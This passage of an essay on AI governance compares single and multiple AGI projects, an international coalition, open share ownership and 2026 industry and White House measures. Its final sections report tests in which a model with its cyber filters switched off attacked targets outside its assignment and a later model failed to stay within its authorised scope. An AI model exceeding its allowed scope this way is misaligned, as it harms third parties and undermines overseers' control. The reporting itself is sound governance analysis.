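Many cures also require clinical trials and delivery, which more intelligence can only partly speed up. Bostrom accepts this for systems just short of AGI and doubts they would reduce death rates quickly. Yet in his models, death rates fall as soon as people successfully launch superintelligence.

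If cures reached patients ten years after superintelligence arrived, building superintelligence a year earlier would still bring the cures a year earlier, so the delay is a weaker objection to speed than it first appears. But the delay makes direct help more valuable, because patients would need existing medicines in the meantime. The clinics and trial networks that serve them now could later test and deliver the new cures, so effort spent on this infrastructure would not be lost.

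### What an extra billion dollars would do

The choice is usually about where to spend additional money. As a rough calculation, suppose the industry must spend $5 trillion, spread evenly over ten years, to build a superintelligence that would then prevent all deaths. An extra $1 billion would bring it forward by about 18 hours. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would save about 124,000 people, for roughly $8,000 each. The best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so direct help would do about as well, even if the superintelligence worked perfectly from its first day.

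These numbers are invented, and a smaller total budget would strengthen the case for superintelligence. If $1 trillion were enough, the cost per life would fall to about $1,600. But supporters of superintelligence should also value a life saved today more than other people do, because a child who survives malaria this year might live long enough for superintelligence to extend their life by centuries.

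The premise about risk is decisive. If building superintelligence sooner added even a 1-in-66,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths would equal the 124,000 lives saved. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so nobody can show that spending an extra billion dollars on speed would save lives overall. Spending the same billion on safety might do far more good than spending it on either speed or direct help, if it reduced the risk by even a little. Counting future generations makes the risk matter still more. Even if superintelligence could do everything optimists believe, that would not by itself be a good reason to take money from clinics to build it sooner.

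Putting superintelligence first doesn't require a single dominant actor. Several competing projects might build superintelligences at about the same time, and the leader could dominate the others only with a decisive strategic advantage. Stopping superintelligence might take more central control than building it, because a lasting ban would have to cover every country. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian rule among the dangers of enforcing a pause. He also worries that a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion, could keep postponing the launch, while competition would probably prevent endless delay. This gives people who want superintelligence soon a reason to oppose a single controller.

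## Arrangements between one controller and many

Several designs fall between a single world ruler and no restrictions at all. They would restrict the few uses of AI that could cause a catastrophe and spread the rest widely. Most of their weaknesses come from the power that enforcing the restrictions gives to whoever does it.

### One Western project or several

The United States could merge the leading Western AI projects or close all but one of them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether it should, considering racing, concentration of power and the security of the models.

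A single project would have no Western rival to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain may be small, because regulators could restrain several projects, and competitors also have reasons to be careful. For instance, competitors look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooled computing power gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American politicians who had defended the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to call a pause.

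Merging AI companies into a single project would certainly make power more concentrated. Engineers at rival companies are among the few people who could detect a secret loyalty in another company's model, and a merger would remove those rivals. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, whereas a monopoly could keep them for itself. The government could order a single project to share its systems, but it could drop that rule more easily than a company could escape competition.

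A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might try harder and sooner.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would make a permanent dictatorship more likely. That guess depends partly on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a single project. Hadshar and Davidson also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

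Critics in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an online discussion of the essay, put more weight on theft. One of them supposes that spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there are three projects, and spies who divide their efforts have a 33% chance with each, the chance that they steal at least one model is

*1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 70%*

With the critic's invented numbers, each of the three projects would have to keep the spies' chance of success down to about 21% for the three together to be as secure as the single project. A defender of the essay replied that security only has to be good enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard.

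Critics also worry that more projects create more chances for error. They apply Bostrom's urn to AI, with each project that builds AGI drawing a ball. They think one misaligned system could do more harm than the aligned ones could repair. Defenders answer that one careful project might save everyone, for example by finding an alignment method that others can copy. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of aligning its AGI.

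| Projects | At least one succeeds | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% |

With five projects, at least one would almost certainly solve alignment and at least one would fail, so the dispute is about whether the success or the failure would decide the outcome. Critics reasonably doubt that a company that solved alignment would share its solution, since doing so would give valuable secrets to its competitors. However, projects that used similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of projects would matter much less. One defender, who had become more worried about racing since the essay appeared, still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

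### One developer and many sellers

Another way to limit a single project is to restrict it to training the basic models and testing them for catastrophic risks. The law would bar it from selling to the public, lobbying politicians or buying media companies. Several private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them, so customers who disliked one seller could go to another. Nobody in the West would race to train a bigger model, because only one project could do so.

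However, the sellers would depend entirely on the project, which would have each new model before they did. The project could use that model to speed up its own research while giving the sellers an older one. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

Another arrangement would keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. To prevent the leading developer from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Forethought suggests requiring it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. But the weights could then be stolen from any rival that bought them, as well as from the leader.

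### A coalition of democracies

Several governments could own a single project together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members could not train large models outside the project without its permission.

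The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, and governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and individuals would have none. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

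The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds without help. The rule about founders would then protect the allies, because it lets any four of the nine block a major decision.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that shuts the data centres down, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. These safeguards would help only if they kept working against a government with soldiers at half the sites and an AGI to help it. One leader might also threaten to use the switch to extract concessions.

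Each country's votes are fixed because, as Forethought points out, a country with AGI might rapidly create digital citizens, and under one person, one vote, it could take over by outgrowing the others. One country, one vote would give a person in any of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much say as an American. Forethought would limit control to democracies, partly because adding more powerholders matters less once there are many.

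Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models, 10% of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would not train large models without permission or attack members. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The income would be modest, at about $14 a year for each person outside the founding countries if the project made $1 trillion a year. These countries would also have no say in whether members kept the promise about sovereignty.

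The model for this is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had 60.1% of the votes under interim agreements signed in 1964. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from its partners, but for some, including those on budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. The partners accepted American dominance because they were promised a renegotiation. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill's project would also be temporary, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

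Intelsat shows that a dominant country can hand over some control on schedule. But the United States still needed its partners when it did so, because a satellite network is useless without ground stations in other countries. It now needs allies for AI chips, but might not need them if a superintelligence automated the supply chain. The time limit is therefore most likely to fail after a country builds superintelligence, which is the case it is meant for. A deadline before AGI, while the allies could still withhold equipment, would be easier to enforce.

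MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible option, though he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He would also have the project train models perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would also create a lead long enough to allow pauses.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors in many countries would then have a reason to defend the companies' property rights,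 and rival states could share in the profits without winning a race to build AGI.

Bostrom argues that worldwide ownership of shares would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. It would be 0.96 if every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. He estimates that it would be 0.90–0.92 with worldwide ownership of shares.

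Both figures are extremely unequal, and the comparison assumes that income and influence go together, which they might not. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and wants votes to be widely distributed too, but investors could not insist on that if the founders already had control.

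Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to AI. The host government might ban exports of the best systems for military reasons, so shareholders abroad could receive dividends from a product that nobody in their own country is allowed to use.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects several objections to the open global investment model, including that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize an AGI company. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American bonds, which suggests that they trust the government to keep its financial commitments. This is only modest reassurance, because no government has yet had so much to gain from breaking one. Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks moral condemnation is a better response than punishing people financially for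 following existing incentives, though he would accept higher taxes.

Bostrom also admits that lawmakers could not keep up with a very fast intelligence explosion. Much would then depend on the values and competence of a few executives and officials. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. He sees it as close to present practice, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company and in many suppliers of AI equipment.

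### Practice in 2026

Companies and governments have not adopted any of these designs in full. The closest thing to a working compromise is to release a model generally but withhold its most dangerous functions. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale. It began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

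OpenAI decides who belongs to that group. Because it keeps the weights, it can tighten the limits later. But the limits depend on filters, which block dangerous requests without making the model itself safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

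Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its authorised scope. The company's caution is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself.

Outside evaluators could make such decisions less dependent on one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but slowing down alone may only let a competitor take the lead. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need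 to slow down.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord also covers models that are far from superhuman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, although the company has its own superintelligence team.

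The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and different companies' audits would be difficult to compare. The accord also leaves companies in control of what they build. It calls for them to supervise themselves better but gives the public and other countries no say.

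The government has since tried to make these promises firmer. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among those the force will consult. The force has 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton said in a television interview that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during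 testing.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had already objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

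Mandatory reporting would add legal force, but officials would mostly learn about a problem after it has happened. It would also do nothing to stop the government from misusing AI. A company that answers only to the president is a weak check on the president, so independent courts, legislators and competing suppliers would still matter.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys give some idea of whom people would want in charge. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), published more than three years before ChatGPT's release, reports that university researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents having at least a fair amount of confidence in each.

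For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 how much they trusted different governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is awkward for MacAskill's coalition, in which the United States has most of the votes and the European Union is not a founder.

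In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI development, and answers on an unfamiliar subject can depend heavily on the choices offered.

None of these surveys included a question about choosing between one controller and many. Forethought cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern their own country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. Forethought takes this as a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a vote of the whole world. But people who would welcome a strong leader at home might still object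 to a foreign leader controlling their AI.
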